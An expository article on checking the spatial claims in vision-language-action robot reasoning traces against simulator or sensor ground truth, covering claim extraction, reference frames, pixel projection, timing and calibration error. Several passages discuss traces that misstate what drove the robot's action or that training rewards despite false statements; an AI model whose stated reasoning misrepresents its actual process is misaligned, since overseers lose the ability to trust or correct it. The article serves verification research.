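# Checking the spatial claims in robot reasoning traces against the true state of the scene

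## Robot reasoning traces and the spatial claims they contain

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output robot actions. Developers usually build them by further training a vision-language model, which generates text in response to images, on recordings of robots at work. The simplest VLA models produce actions directly, with no intermediate output. At each step, OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, generates seven tokens, the units in which a language model takes in and produces text. These tokens encode the next motion of the arm and gripper.

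Other VLA models generate a passage of text, called a reasoning trace, before they generate the action. A trace that refers to the scene and the robot's own body is usually called embodied chain-of-thought, after the practice of having a language model work through a problem in writing before it answers. These traces contain many grounded spatial claims, which are statements about position, extent, relation, contact or movement that are true or false of the physical scene, such as "The cup is to the left of the gripper." A program can score this claim without asking a person, because a simulator stores the cup's exact position and a real robot's cameras and joint sensors provide an estimate of it. This leaves open how to do the scoring properly and how much a score helps explain why the robot moved as it did.

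### The fields of an embodied chain-of-thought

The format comes from Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained OpenVLA to generate six fields in a fixed order, followed by the action. Here is an invented trace in that format for a tabletop task. Coordinates are in pixels from the top left corner of a 256 × 256 image, and each box lists its left, top, right and bottom edges.

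```
TASK:     Put the cup on the plate.
PLAN:     Move to the cup. Grasp the cup. Move to the plate. Release the cup.
SUBTASK:  The cup is still on the table and must be reached first. Move to the cup.
MOVE:     The cup is to the left of the gripper. Move left.
GRIPPER:  [148, 92]
OBJECTS:  cup [60, 110, 92, 150], plate [170, 120, 226, 168]
ACTION:   (seven numbers for the arm and gripper)
```

TASK restates the instruction, and the paraphrase can contain a spatial claim. In one run that Zawalski and colleagues show, the model rewrote "the leftmost object" as the pink toy, which is correct only if the pink toy is the leftmost object on the table. PLAN lists the steps of the whole job and contains few claims about any single moment. SUBTASK picks the step that is due now, so it contains a claim about progress. One published trace includes "The robot has grasped the carrot", which is a claim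 about contact.

MOVE gives a direction, usually with a reason. The direction phrase follows a fixed template that combines forward or backward, left or right, up or down, tilting, rotating, and opening or closing the gripper. The template allows 729 phrases, but 54 of them account for nearly all of the training data. GRIPPER gives the gripper's pixel position in the image, and OBJECTS names the things in the scene and gives a bounding box for each. GRIPPER and OBJECTS are the easiest fields to score because they already give positions as numbers. Software produced the training labels for all six fields, so the labels also contain errors.

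The order of the fields limits which ones can influence others. A model of this kind generates text from left to right, and each token can depend only on what came before it. In the trace above, the direction "Move left" precedes the cup's box, so the box cannot have been the source of the direction. It can still influence the action, which comes last. Zawalski and colleagues also tried a version with the boxes directly after the plan, where a wrong box could lead to a wrong direction as well as a wrong action.

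Generating this text takes time, since each step requires about 350 tokens instead of seven. To reduce the delay, the main experiments kept the higher-level parts of the trace fixed for five steps in a row, so a SUBTASK line may describe the scene as it was several steps earlier.

Over 314 trials per model on a real robot arm, the version with embodied reasoning succeeded 66% of the time from the familiar camera view, compared with 44% for OpenVLA trained on the same robot data. A version that reasoned only about subtasks, without boxes or gripper positions, succeeded 48% of the time, so most of the gain came with the spatial fields. Those fields may not directly affect the robot's actions, though, because learning to generate boxes could by itself improve a model's perception.

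### What later models generate

Few later systems kept the six fields as they were. Some kept the coordinates and dropped most of the prose. *GraspVLA* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a grasping model that generates three outputs in order, with no sentences between them: a box around the target in the image, a grasp pose (the position and orientation the gripper should take) in the robot's own three-dimensional frame, and an action chunk (a short sequence of actions from a single model call).

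Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *MolmoAct* that describing a three-dimensional path in words loses too much spatial information. Their model instead generates 100 tokens that encode a coarse depth map of the scene, then a path of one to five image points with coordinates from 0 to 255, and then the action. The path's first point is a claim about the gripper's current location, which a checker can score immediately. Any remaining points, up to four, are claims about where the gripper should be later, which a checker can score only after the robot moves.

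In *ThinkAct* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a large model generates reasoning text and a compact internal vector, the plan latent, which it can decode into a series of image points for the gripper's path, with coordinates between 0 and 1. A separate, smaller model produces the actions from the plan latent and never receives the text, so the text can affect the movement only through that vector. *CoA-VLA* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts coordinates inside ordinary sentences, such as one that lists candidate grasping points on a hammer.

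Other traces contain no numbers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, shows a humanoid packing a bag while its model generates lines with a "next step" (pick up the yellow tennis ball with the left hand) and a "motion description" (left arm moves forward), using qualifiers such as "slightly". Parada (2026) announced the successor in July 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, but did not describe the form of its written reasoning. Coarse position words, such as "center-left", are also common. The labelling prompt in *Mind to Hand* (2025) asks for locations such as left, right, center, above or below. Checking such a claim requires first deciding where "center" stops and "left" begins.

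Other models work with pieces of the image. The model in *VCoT-Grasp* (2025) predicts a box for the target. The system then crops and enlarges that region and feeds it back to the model, which predicts a grasp. In *VLA-Thinker*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) let a model interrupt its own text with requests to zoom in on part of the image. The choice of region is a weak spatial claim, since it implies that something relevant lies inside. Some models do their intermediate reasoning without relying on sentences about the scene. For example, *CoT-VLA* predicts future camera frames as visual goals, and *ACoT-VLA* (2026) reasons in terms of intended actions.

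Developers also favour shorter traces for the sake of speed. According to Ai2, which developed MolmoAct, one action call took 6,700 milliseconds in the original model and takes about 180 milliseconds in the base version of MolmoAct 2. A variant that adds depth reasoning takes 790 milliseconds. The variant's model card, *MolmoAct2-Think-LIBERO*, describes a 10 by 10 grid of depth codes that the model generates before it acts. Researchers can compare this grid with a measured depth map, but they would have to decode it before they could read it as an explanation.

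### Why a trace needs checking

Developers present traces as a way to understand and correct a robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, people can use the trace to inspect the planned actions and predict the next steps, which should help trust and safety. Zawalski and colleagues describe a robot that failed to pick up a screwdriver, and its trace showed that the model had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. They also let a person interrupt the robot once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall", had ChatGPT revise the trace to reflect the remark, and gave the new trace to the model. They report a 48% increase in success on their hardest tasks, where the robot alone had succeeded 32% of the time.

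These uses assume that the text is related to the movement. Zawalski and colleagues note that the model could write one plan and then depart from it when choosing the action, though in their experience traces and actions "often correlate strongly". Research on text-only language models gives more reason for doubt, because it has found cases where the written reasoning omits or misstates what determined the answer. There is no obvious reason why VLA models, which are built from the same components, would be exempt.

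Training does not necessarily make the reasoning more accurate. The reinforcement learning stage of Wang and colleagues rewards a run for completing the task, with a small bonus for correct formatting, but does not reward correct reasoning, so a run that contains false statements can still earn the full reward. Developers know about the problem. The prompt in *$R^3$* (2026), a project that trains robots to reason in free text, forbids the model to invent object locations or contacts and warns that the model's previous response may contain hallucinations. The model may not follow these instructions, so someone still has to measure whether it does.

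### Accuracy, consistency and dependence

"Is the trace right?" runs together several questions that need different evidence.

Accuracy is agreement between a claim and the reference state, meaning the simulator or sensor record used to score the claim. Measuring it requires only the claim and the record, so the robot need not move. Reasoning-action consistency is agreement between the action stated in the trace and the action the robot then takes. It does not depend on the true position of the cup. If the stated action is a move to the left and the robot moves left, the two are consistent even if the cup is on the right. Causal dependence means that the action changes in the corresponding way when someone changes the claim and holds all else fixed. Testing for it requires altering the trace and running the model again, because observation alone cannot show whether the action depends on the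 claim.

The answers can differ, as this example shows. Suppose a model is instructed to pick up a cup, which is on the left of a table with a bowl on the right. Before acting, the model generates only a box for its target. In the first three rows below, it has put its "cup" box around the bowl. The third column gives the result when a tester moves the box to the other object and reruns the model on the same image.

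| Box labelled "cup" | Arm goes to | After the tester moves the box, arm goes to | Accurate? | Consistent? | Dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| around the bowl | bowl | cup | no | yes | yes |
| around the bowl | bowl | bowl | no | yes | no |
| around the bowl | cup | cup | no | no | no |
| around the cup | cup | cup | yes | yes | no |

In the first row, the trace is false but useful, because the box sent the arm the wrong way and correcting the box corrects the robot. The second row looks identical until the tester intervenes. The model has probably mistaken the bowl for a cup while processing the image, and the mistake has affected the box and the arm separately, so editing the text does not correct the movement. In the third row, the robot does its job, but its trace misleads whoever reads it. The fourth row is a problem for anyone who relies on quick checks, because the box is correct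 and the arm goes to it, even though the box did not influence the movement.

That last case is possible because of how these models work. Lee and colleagues write out the order of generation for MolmoAct as a product of probabilities. With *I* for the image, *T* for the instruction, *d* for the depth tokens, *τ* for the path and *a* for the action, it is in short form

$$p(d, \tau, a \mid I, T) = p(d \mid I, T)\; p(\tau \mid I, T, d)\; p(a \mid I, T, d, \tau).$$

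The final factor contains both the path and the image. The action may therefore depend on the path, but it does not have to, because a well-trained model could work out the movement directly from the image. The same is true of GraspVLA, whose action component receives the internal representations of both the camera images and the box.

In at least one system, according to its developers, the robot's actions do not depend on the readable reasoning trace. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) describes a model that reasons in compact internal vectors and uses a separate component to turn them into readable text. The paper acknowledges that this text is sometimes plausible but inaccurate, and adds that the errors do not affect the robot's actions because the text serves only for interpretability. An accuracy check on such text therefore tests a description that the robot does not act on. The description may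 still match the movement fairly well, since both come from the same internal reasoning, but correcting a mistake in it would not change what the robot does.

Most people want a trace to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the action. Accuracy and consistency together don't establish faithfulness, as the fourth row of the table shows. Causal dependence comes closer because it concerns what produced the movement, but a test of dependence covers only the claim that the tester changed. A robot's action could depend on the cup's box and nothing else in the trace, or on both the box and something in the image that the trace never mentions.

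## Turning a trace into claims that can be scored

A checker has to split a trace into separate statements because it cannot score a whole paragraph at once. For each statement, it must record the type of claim, the objects it refers to, the coordinate frame it uses, and the moment it describes. The checker can then mark the statement as scorable if some record of the scene could show it to be true or false.

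The closest published procedure comes from work on questions about still images. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, prompt a multimodal language model to pull every spatial judgement out of a written chain of reasoning. Each judgement becomes a short record with the objects involved, the relation between them, the type of judgement and the reasoning step it came from. Their four types are existence, position in the image, relations such as left or right in the image, and relative depth. A robot trace needs more types, because it also covers the gripper, contact and movement, but the format carries over. Here is a record for one sentence of the cup trace shown earlier:

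```
TEXT:       The cup is to the left of the gripper.
TYPE:       spatial relation
REFERENTS:  cup_1, gripper
FRAME:      robot base
TIME:       when the camera took the image
FIELD:      MOVE
SCORABLE:   yes, from the state at that time
```

The FIELD entry records where in the trace an error arose. Yang and colleagues found that the share of judgements supported by the image fell as the reasoning went on, and a single average per trace would not show this decline.

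Each record should hold the smallest statement that can be true or false on its own. In one trace published by Zawalski and colleagues, a single sentence combines a relation (the red bowl is to the robot's right), a movement (the robot moves right) and a reason (it moves right because the bowl is there). If the bowl is actually on the left but the robot does move right, the relation is false and the movement is true, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them.

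| Type | Example | What would make it true | When to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | cup [60, 110, 92, 150] | The scene contains the cup, and the rectangle fits its outline | At the time of the image |
| Point | grasp the hammer at [120, 88] | The pixel lies on the named object or part | At the time of the image |
| Gripper position | [148, 92] | The gripper appears at this pixel | At the time of the image |
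| Spatial relation | The cup is to the left of the gripper | The two positions satisfy a fixed definition of "left of" | At the time of the image |
| Contact or grasp state | The robot has grasped the carrot | The fingers hold the carrot, so that it moves with the gripper | At the time of the image, with a few steps either side |
| Movement | Move left | The gripper travels left over a fixed number of steps | After those steps |
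| Planned path | (0.12, 0.34), then further points | The gripper passes these points in this order | After the movement |
| Subtask | Move to the cup | This step is due, and the robot then carries it out | Partly at once, partly after the movement |
| Reason | ...so move left | The relation led the model to choose the movement | Not from the scene |

Contact claims need more care than the table suggests. *ESI-Bench* (2026), a set of spatial tasks in a simulator, accepts a contact answer only if the simulator's contact flags support it and the contact looks plausible in the rendered scene. Human reviewers reject scenes in which objects float or pass through each other. Even a correct contact flag does not show that the robot has grasped the carrot, since a finger brushing against it can also set the flag.

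### Two bowls and one name

Suppose two identical bowls stand on a table, one on each side of the gripper, and the trace contains "The bowl is to the left of the gripper." If any bowl can make the claim true, then "to the right" would also be true, and the model cannot get this wrong. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, uses a rule of this kind. A whiteboard counts as being in front of the green plush toy if it is in front of at least one green plush toy that the robot has detected. The rule is sensible for finding candidate destinations but too lenient for checking a trace.

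A simulator usually stores which bowl the task requires, and a claim about the object to be picked up should refer to that bowl. For other claims, the checker can test the claim against both bowls. For example, the claim that the bowl is to the left of the gripper is true if both bowls are, whichever one it refers to. If a claim is true of only one bowl, the checker should mark it as ambiguous and leave it unscored.

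On real images, a detector's scores can reveal the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues compute how clearly a detector has located an object as

$$R_L = \min\big(\sigma(s_1),\ \sigma(s_1 - s_2)\big),$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the detector's two highest scores for that name and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two identical bowls get nearly equal scores, so the difference is close to zero and *R*<sub>L</sub> is at most about 0.5. The method then combines this value with two other reliability values in a weighted geometric mean and treats a result of 0.75 or more as high. With equal weights and perfect values for the other two, an exact tie would come out at 0.5<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 0.79, and pass as reliable. It is safer to test for ties separately.

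The checker should also look up the named object before it compares coordinates. In the case where a model labelled a hammer as the screwdriver, a checker that took the object nearest to the box would find the hammer and report an excellent match. Looking up "screwdriver" first exposes the error, because the box is then compared with the screwdriver's true position.

### Whose left, and which pixels

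If the camera faces the robot from across the table, everything on the robot's left appears on the right of the image. "The cup is to the left of the gripper" is then true in one frame and false in the other, and the sentence doesn't specify which frame it uses. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) describes this omission as common in spatial language and says it can cause serious errors for robots.

An object can also have its own frame of reference. In *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026*, Xie, Lv and colleagues (2026) give the example of the space "to the right of the chair", which is in a different part of the image depending on whether "right" is from the viewpoint of the camera or of a person sitting in the chair. RoboBrain2.5, the vision-language model they used, tended to answer from the camera's viewpoint. It did not reliably convert between frames even when told how, but adding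 a separate conversion step raised the success rate by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points.

A camera mounted on the gripper can reverse a direction too. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) shows GPT-5 planning to move a gripper "forward" to grasp a kettle. That made sense from the camera on the robot's head, but in the gripper's frame the correct direction was backward, and moving forward led to a collision with a cup. On a mobile robot, the frame also moves. *Contextual Observer Grounding* (2026) treats "to the left of the TV" as relative to where the observer was at the time, so the checker has to store the camera's position with the image.

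The training data can sometimes show which frame of reference a spatial word uses. Zawalski and colleagues derived their direction phrases from the robot's proprioception, its own measurements of its joints and gripper, so "Move left" should follow the robot's axes. The frame is less certain for relations such as "below", because a language model wrote the explanations that contain them, working from the instruction, a scene description and the list of movements. One published trace reads "The sponge is below the robot, so move down". "Below" could mean lower in height or lower in the image, and only the first reading supports moving down.

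If neither the training data nor the prompt specifies a reference frame, the checker can compute the relation in each plausible frame and score the claim only if the results agree. Choosing whichever frame makes the claim true would hide the errors that the check should find.

Pixel coordinates raise a similar problem, because the model may receive a different image from the one the camera recorded. Suppose a camera produces images of 640 × 480 pixels and the model receives 256 × 256. If the software squeezes the whole image into the square, a horizontal camera coordinate *x* becomes

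$$x' = \tfrac{256}{640}\,x = 0.4\,x.$$

If it first cuts 80 pixels from each side to leave a 480 × 480 square, the same coordinate becomes

$$x' = \tfrac{256}{480}\,(x - 80).$$

If a cup's left edge is at *x* = 150 in the camera image, the first rule puts it at 60 and the second at about 37. A checker that uses the wrong rule would report an error of 23 pixels for a perfect box around a cup only 32 pixels wide. Coordinates between 0 and 1, which *Fast-ThinkAct* uses for its path points, stay the same when the image is resized but not when it is cropped. The checker should therefore project the reference positions from three dimensions into the camera image, then apply the model's own image processing to them.

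### Defining "left of" over 3D positions

With the frame fixed, a spatial relation can become a comparison of numbers. Quartey defines eight such comparators over three-dimensional positions, with a single point for each object. In this convention a larger *x* is further back, a larger *y* is further left and a larger *z* is higher. For objects *a* and *b* and a threshold *τ*, four of the definitions are:

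- *a* is left of *b* if $y_a - y_b \geq \tau$
- *a* is in front of *b* if $x_b - x_a > \tau$
- *a* is above *b* if $z_a - z_b \geq \tau$
- *a* is next to *b* if $\lVert a - b \rVert < \tau$

"Right of", "behind" and "below" reverse the first three. "Between" requires an object to lie within *τ* of the line segment joining the other two. If the cup is at (0.42, 0.18, 0.05) and the gripper at (0.40, 0.00, 0.20), in metres, the difference in *y* is 0.18. This exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the cup is left of the gripper.

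These definitions are easy to compute and inspect, but they differ from ordinary usage in predictable ways. "Above" compares only heights, so a jar on a shelf across the room counts as above the bowl on the table, though most people would expect the jar to be roughly over the bowl. "Left of" ignores the other two axes, so an object 6 cm to the left and two metres behind counts as left, though anyone describing the scene would probably say "behind".

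The test for "next to" can give the wrong answer because it measures the distance between single points and ignores the objects' size. With a threshold of 30 cm, two boxes that are each 40 cm wide and touch side by side fail the test, since their centres are 40 cm apart. Two cups 25 cm apart pass it, even with a kettle between them.

Some repairs are simple. For "above", a checker can require the two objects to overlap when viewed from overhead. For "next to", it can measure the distance between the objects' surfaces. For "left of", it can require the sideways distance to exceed the distance in depth. Borderline cases remain. A cup 4.9 cm to the left fails a 5 cm threshold that a cup at 5.1 cm passes, though few people would see a difference. A checker can leave a band around the threshold unscored, or report results for several thresholds. The designer should choose the definitions before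 seeing the results.

### When a claim is supposed to hold

"The cup is to the left of the gripper" describes the present, and the image shows whether it is true. "Move left" describes an intention, which doesn't become false if someone bumps the arm a second later. Comparing an intention with the later movement therefore measures consistency between reasoning and action, not accuracy. The comparison should cover the same time window as the phrase. Zawalski and colleagues took each direction phrase in their training data from the next four time steps, so a check on their model should also use four. A window of twenty might include a turn that the phrase didn't cover.

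Longer steps need a start and an end. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) assign each step of a task to a video interval that includes its first moment but not its last, so no moment belongs to two steps. The boundaries fall at visible events such as the release of an object. They then divide the intervals into small actions such as reaching and grasping, each with its own timestamps. They worked from recorded video and made a second pass over uncertain boundaries, but still kept only about 60% of the candidate segments after screening.

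Timing is even harder when a robot reuses old reasoning. According to *TacitVLA* (2026), models with embodied chain-of-thought run at 0.3 to 0.5 steps per second, compared with 3 to 4 for the same architecture without reasoning at run time. Developers therefore keep using old text while the robot moves. *Fast ECoT* (2025) reuses the task and plan text across steps and refreshes it in the background, so one trace can contain statements written at different times. The system in *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) takes about 10 seconds to generate a single trace before the robot starts, then relies on it for the whole task. Its known failures include cases where the scene changes after planning.

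A gripper moving at 10 cm per second travels 10 cm during one second of reuse. In the cup trace, the gripper starts at a horizontal position of 148 and the centre of the cup is at 76, so the cup is 72 pixels to the left. If the camera looks straight down and 4 pixels correspond to 1 cm, that distance is 18 cm.

| Time since the image | True gripper position | Error in the reused position | "The cup is to the left of the gripper" |
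|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 148 | 0 pixels | true |
| 1 s | 108 | 40 pixels (10 cm) | true |
| 2 s | 68 | 80 pixels (20 cm) | false |

The coordinate is very inaccurate after one second, while the relation stays true until the gripper passes the cup at 1.8 seconds. A checker should score both fields against the state at the time of the image, because the model had to rely on that image. It can then score them again at the time of each action to measure how much false text was still in use.

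Reusing old text does not always hurt the robot's performance. Zawalski and colleagues measured 72% success when they reused the higher-level reasoning for five steps and 63% when they regenerated everything, though over only 25 trials. A version that also reused its boxes scored 60% over 106 trials, against 69% for their base model, but it differed in other ways too. In a test on long simulated tasks, *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reports a fall from 92.0% to 85.2% when a model simply reused old internal features instead of current ones. This shows that outdated information can hurt performance, but because the features were not text, it does not show that outdated sentences would have the same effect.

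### Coverage

Many statements drop out along the way, because they are ambiguous, borderline or not about the scene at all. Coverage is the share that remains:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{statements scored}}{\text{all statements}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{statements scored as true}}{\text{statements scored}}.$$

The cup trace contains 13 statements, not counting the action itself: the restated task, four plan steps, three statements under SUBTASK, two under MOVE, the gripper position and two boxes. With only the state at the time of the image, a checker can score five of them (38% coverage): the cup being on the table, its position relative to the gripper, the gripper's pixel and the two boxes. With the next movement as well, it can score "Move left" and "Move to the cup", raising coverage to 54%. With a record of the whole run, it can also compare the four plan steps with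 the order of events, raising coverage to 85%. The restated task and the claim that the cup "must be reached first" remain unscored.

Accuracy can be high even when coverage, the share of judgements that get a conclusive label, is low. Yang and colleagues label each judgement as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, then divide the number supported by the number supported or contradicted. A trace with two supported judgements and eighteen inconclusive ones would score 100%, with 10% coverage. Leaving out inconclusive judgements is reasonable, since counting them as errors would penalise the model for the detector's weakness, but readers need to see coverage alongside accuracy.

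Coverage doesn't measure how much a trace contains. A model that generates one correct box and nothing else has 100% accuracy and 100% coverage. Length does vary widely between models. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on spatial questions about photographs and compared their reasoning with reference chains averaging 145 tokens. GPT-5.4 generated about a quarter of the reference length and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about a third, while InternVL3.5-8B generated seven times the reference length. The study therefore scores completeness separately, by checking whether the reasoning includes the relations needed to support the answer. For robot traces, a simpler precaution is to report the number of scored claims per trace, broken down by type. Otherwise a model could raise its average by repeatedly giving the box of a plate that never moves.

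The unit of counting also matters, because two papers could report very different error rates for the same text if one counts individual claims and the other counts whole steps. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses both kinds of measure. A reasoning step that mentions three objects, two of which are in the image, gets a grounding score of 0.67. The same step counts as a complete failure in the hallucination rate, which is the share of steps with at least one unsupported claim.

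### What stays outside

The reasons a trace gives for a movement can't be checked against the state of the scene. A simulator can confirm that the bowl is on the right and that the robot moved right, but not that the first led to the second. These reasons also call for caution because the robot model of Zawalski and colleagues was trained on explanations written after the fact, by a language model that already knew each movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) looks for faithfulness violations at each stage from observation to action, not only between reasoning and action.

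A checker cannot score relevance for a similar reason. It can confirm that a mug stands near the cup, but not that the mug was worth mentioning. It can compare a goal with the instruction, but it cannot score the goal against the scene, because no arrangement of objects makes a goal true or false.

Some models do not reason in text, so their reasoning cannot be split into statements. *Fast-ThinkAct* replaces about 250 tokens of written reasoning with six internal vectors, which cuts the time per decision from about 7.5 seconds in an earlier seven-billion-parameter model to 0.8 seconds in its own three-billion-parameter version. These vectors are lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so they cannot be checked against the scene. An error in the optional text version could come from the component that writes it, so scoring that text would not reliably test the reasoning. The model also outputs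 five image points for the gripper's path. A checker can score those, but they show only where the gripper should go, not what the model took the scene to contain.

In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) describe a model that generates up to two internal "thoughts" per planning horizon and produces actions from them without ever decoding them into text. They argue that words are too coarse for control, since one written step can span many action chunks. To see what the thoughts contain, they plotted them in two dimensions while a robot sorted clothes. When the target socks landed on the other side of the workspace partway through a run, the plotted thoughts moved towards the pattern seen in runs where the socks had started there. This suggests that the thoughts carry information about the socks' location, but the plot doesn't give a position to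 compare with the true one, so there is no claim to score.

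## Getting the true state of the scene from a simulator or from sensors

Spatial claims can be scored only against a record of the scene. A simulator's record is exact, but an estimate from a real robot's sensors can be off by more than the errors it is used to detect.

### Reading the state from a simulator

A physics simulator stores the position and orientation of every object, because it needs them to compute the next moment. For the cup scene in the earlier examples, the stored state might include these lines, with distances in metres:

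```
cup_1      position (0.42,  0.18, 0.05)   mask number 7
plate_1    position (0.45, -0.22, 0.01)   mask number 8
gripper    position (0.40,  0.00, 0.20)   finger width 0.080
contacts   cup_1 with table, plate_1 with table
```

The number after each name distinguishes identical objects. Each position is the origin of the object's model, which may lie at the object's base or on its handle, so a checker that scores "left of" should compare the objects' centres instead. The checker should also read the state at the same simulation step as the image.

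Contact flags list the pairs of bodies that touch at that step, and the finger width is the gap between the gripper's fingers. The claim "The robot has grasped the carrot" needs both, along with a third test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-GST*, describe a system that tries out planned movements in a virtual copy of a real scene. They assume that a grasped object keeps a fixed position relative to the gripper,

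$$p_{\text{rel}} = R^{-1}\,(p_{\text{object}} - p_{\text{gripper}}),$$

where *R* is the gripper's orientation. A checker can turn the assumption into a test. If both fingers touch the carrot, the finger width matches its thickness, and *p*<sub>rel</sub> stays constant while the gripper moves, then the robot is holding the carrot. The gripper has to be moving, because a carrot that lies on the table under a motionless gripper also has a constant relative position.

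Other relations need thresholds even when every number is exact. *ESI-Bench* counts one object as resting on another only if the first object's lowest point is at least 2 cm above the second's. Their outlines from above must also overlap by at least 0.1 in intersection over union (IoU), the area the outlines share divided by the total area they cover. A separate test rejects objects that tilt by more than about 26 degrees.

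These rules suit a benchmark that first scales its stacked objects to the same width and depth, but they can fail on ordinary tableware. A cup 8 cm wide in the middle of a plate 26 cm wide has an overlap of 64/676, or about 0.095. A checker that used the rule would mark "The cup is on the plate" as false. Anyone who reuses such a threshold should first test it on objects from their own scenes.

*ESI-Bench* also leaves out the hardest contact cases. In its contact questions, two objects either touch or stand more than 5 cm apart, but a gripper closing on a cup passes through every distance in between. Simulators often use simplified shapes to compute collisions, so a contact flag may switch on slightly before the image shows the objects touching.

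*ESI-Bench* uses simulation because many of the facts it asks about, such as what a container holds or whether two objects touch, are hard to label in a real scene without extra sensors or manual inspection. A simulator also makes it possible to vary one difficulty, such as occlusion, while the right answer stays known. *ESI-Bench* does not claim that results in the simulator carry over directly to real robots, which also have to cope with sensor noise and imperfect movement. A model's traces may also be less accurate on rendered images if it was trained on real recordings, or on real images if it was trained in the simulator.

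### Boxes for visible and hidden parts

Along with each image, a simulator can render a segmentation mask, a second image in which every pixel holds the number of the object visible there. If *M*(*x*, *y*) is the number at a pixel and the cup is number 7, the reference box is

$$\big[\min x,\ \min y,\ \max x + 1,\ \max y + 1\big] \quad \text{over all pixels with } M(x, y) = 7.$$

The added 1 accounts for the width of the last pixel. A single stray pixel can stretch this box across the image. This is rarely a problem with a rendered mask, but a mask estimated from a photograph by a vision model may need cleaning first.

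The mask covers only the visible part of an object. If a kettle hides the left half of the cup, the reference box shrinks from [60, 110, 92, 150] to [76, 110, 92, 150], half the area. The checker can get the full extent by rendering the cup alone from the same camera and taking the box from that mask. It could instead project the eight corners of the cup's three-dimensional box into the image. This is faster but usually makes the box too large, because the corners stick out beyond a round cup.

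Which box is right depends on what the model learned to generate. Training boxes from an object detector usually surround the visible part, though a detector sometimes extends a box behind whatever is in the way. If the convention is unclear, the checker can compute

$$\text{visible fraction} = \frac{\text{pixels in the visible mask}}{\text{pixels in the full mask}}$$

and report objects that are at least 90% visible separately from the rest. The two conventions nearly agree for the first group. A fraction of zero means that the camera could not see the object at all. A box for such an object may be a good guess or a memory from an earlier image, but the current image doesn't support it.

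### From joint angles to a pixel

A real robot has no stored scene state, but it does measure its own joints, and those measurements are enough to predict where the gripper appears in a camera image. The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the joint angles with the known lengths of the arm's segments to get the gripper's position and orientation relative to the robot's base.
2. Choose a point on the gripper, such as the midpoint between the fingertips.
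3. Convert that point into the camera's coordinates, using the camera's measured position and direction.
4. Project it into the image, using the camera's focal length and image centre.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a study from Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and other institutions, gives the formulas. With the robot's base as the common frame, they amount to

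$$(X, Y, Z) = T_{\text{base}\to\text{camera}}\; T_{\text{gripper}\to\text{base}}\; p_{\text{gripper}}, \qquad u = f_x \frac{X}{Z} + c_x, \qquad v = f_y \frac{Y}{Z} + c_y.$$

Each *T* converts coordinates from one frame to the next, *Z* is the distance in front of the camera, *f* is the focal length in pixels, and (*c<sub>x</sub>*, *c<sub>y</sub>*) is the image centre.

For example, a camera might have 640 × 480 pixels, a focal length of 600 pixels and its centre at (320, 240). If the fingertips are 6 cm to the right of the camera's axis, 8 cm above it and 80 cm away, their coordinates in metres are (0.06, −0.08, 0.80), since *Y* points down. They project to *u* = 365 and *v* = 180. Resizing the image to 256 × 256 moves this point to (146, 96). In the cup trace, the gripper is at [148, 92], which is 2 pixels too far right and 4 pixels too high.

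The study accepts a projected point only if *Z* is positive and the pixel lies inside the image. It also discards points that jump unrealistically between neighbouring frames. Projection still works when something hides the gripper or the image is blurred, conditions in which detectors tend to fail. In images from a wrist-mounted camera, the gripper stays at almost the same pixel throughout, so the study leaves this label out, and scoring it adds little to a check.

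The choice of point on the gripper also matters. If the training labels mark the middle of the gripper's body and the checker projects the fingertips, which are 6 cm away, the two points can be 45 pixels apart in the camera image. This offset stays fairly constant while the gripper keeps the same orientation and distance from the camera, so plotting the errors before scoring should reveal it.

### An error budget for the reference

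Suppose the measured camera position is 1 cm too far to one side. For an object 0.8 m away and a focal length of 600 pixels, the reference moves by

$$\Delta u = f\,\frac{\Delta X}{Z} = 600 \times \frac{0.01}{0.8} = 7.5 \text{ pixels}.$$

In the squeezed image, this is 3 pixels horizontally or 4 pixels vertically. A calibration error of about 1.2 cm in the right direction would explain the whole gap between [148, 92] and the reference, so the trace might be exactly correct.

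Calibration is not the only source of error. The sizes in this table are assumptions for illustration, not measurements from a particular robot.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Shift in the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 1 cm sideways | 7.5 pixels |
| Camera direction | 0.5 degrees | 5.2 pixels |
| Delay between image and joint reading | 50 milliseconds at 10 cm per second | 3.8 pixels |
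| Fingertip position on the gripper | 3 mm | 2.3 pixels |

If all four errors are in the same direction, the reference is off by about 19 pixels. If they are independent, a typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 10 pixels, or 4 pixels horizontally in the squeezed image. The cup is 32 pixels wide in that image, so a 4-pixel error would noticeably lower the overlap score of a perfect box.

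Errors along the camera's line of sight are harder to detect in the image. If the fingertips in the example were 81 cm away instead of 80, *u* would change by only about half a pixel. A match in the image is therefore weak evidence about distance, and checking a claim such as "the cup is behind the plate" requires a depth measurement.

A calibration error usually stays the same for a whole session, so averaging over many frames doesn't remove it. To estimate its size, someone can mark the fingertips by hand in a few dozen images from different parts of the workspace and compare the marks with the projected points. The tolerance for scoring a gripper claim should be at least the typical difference between the two.

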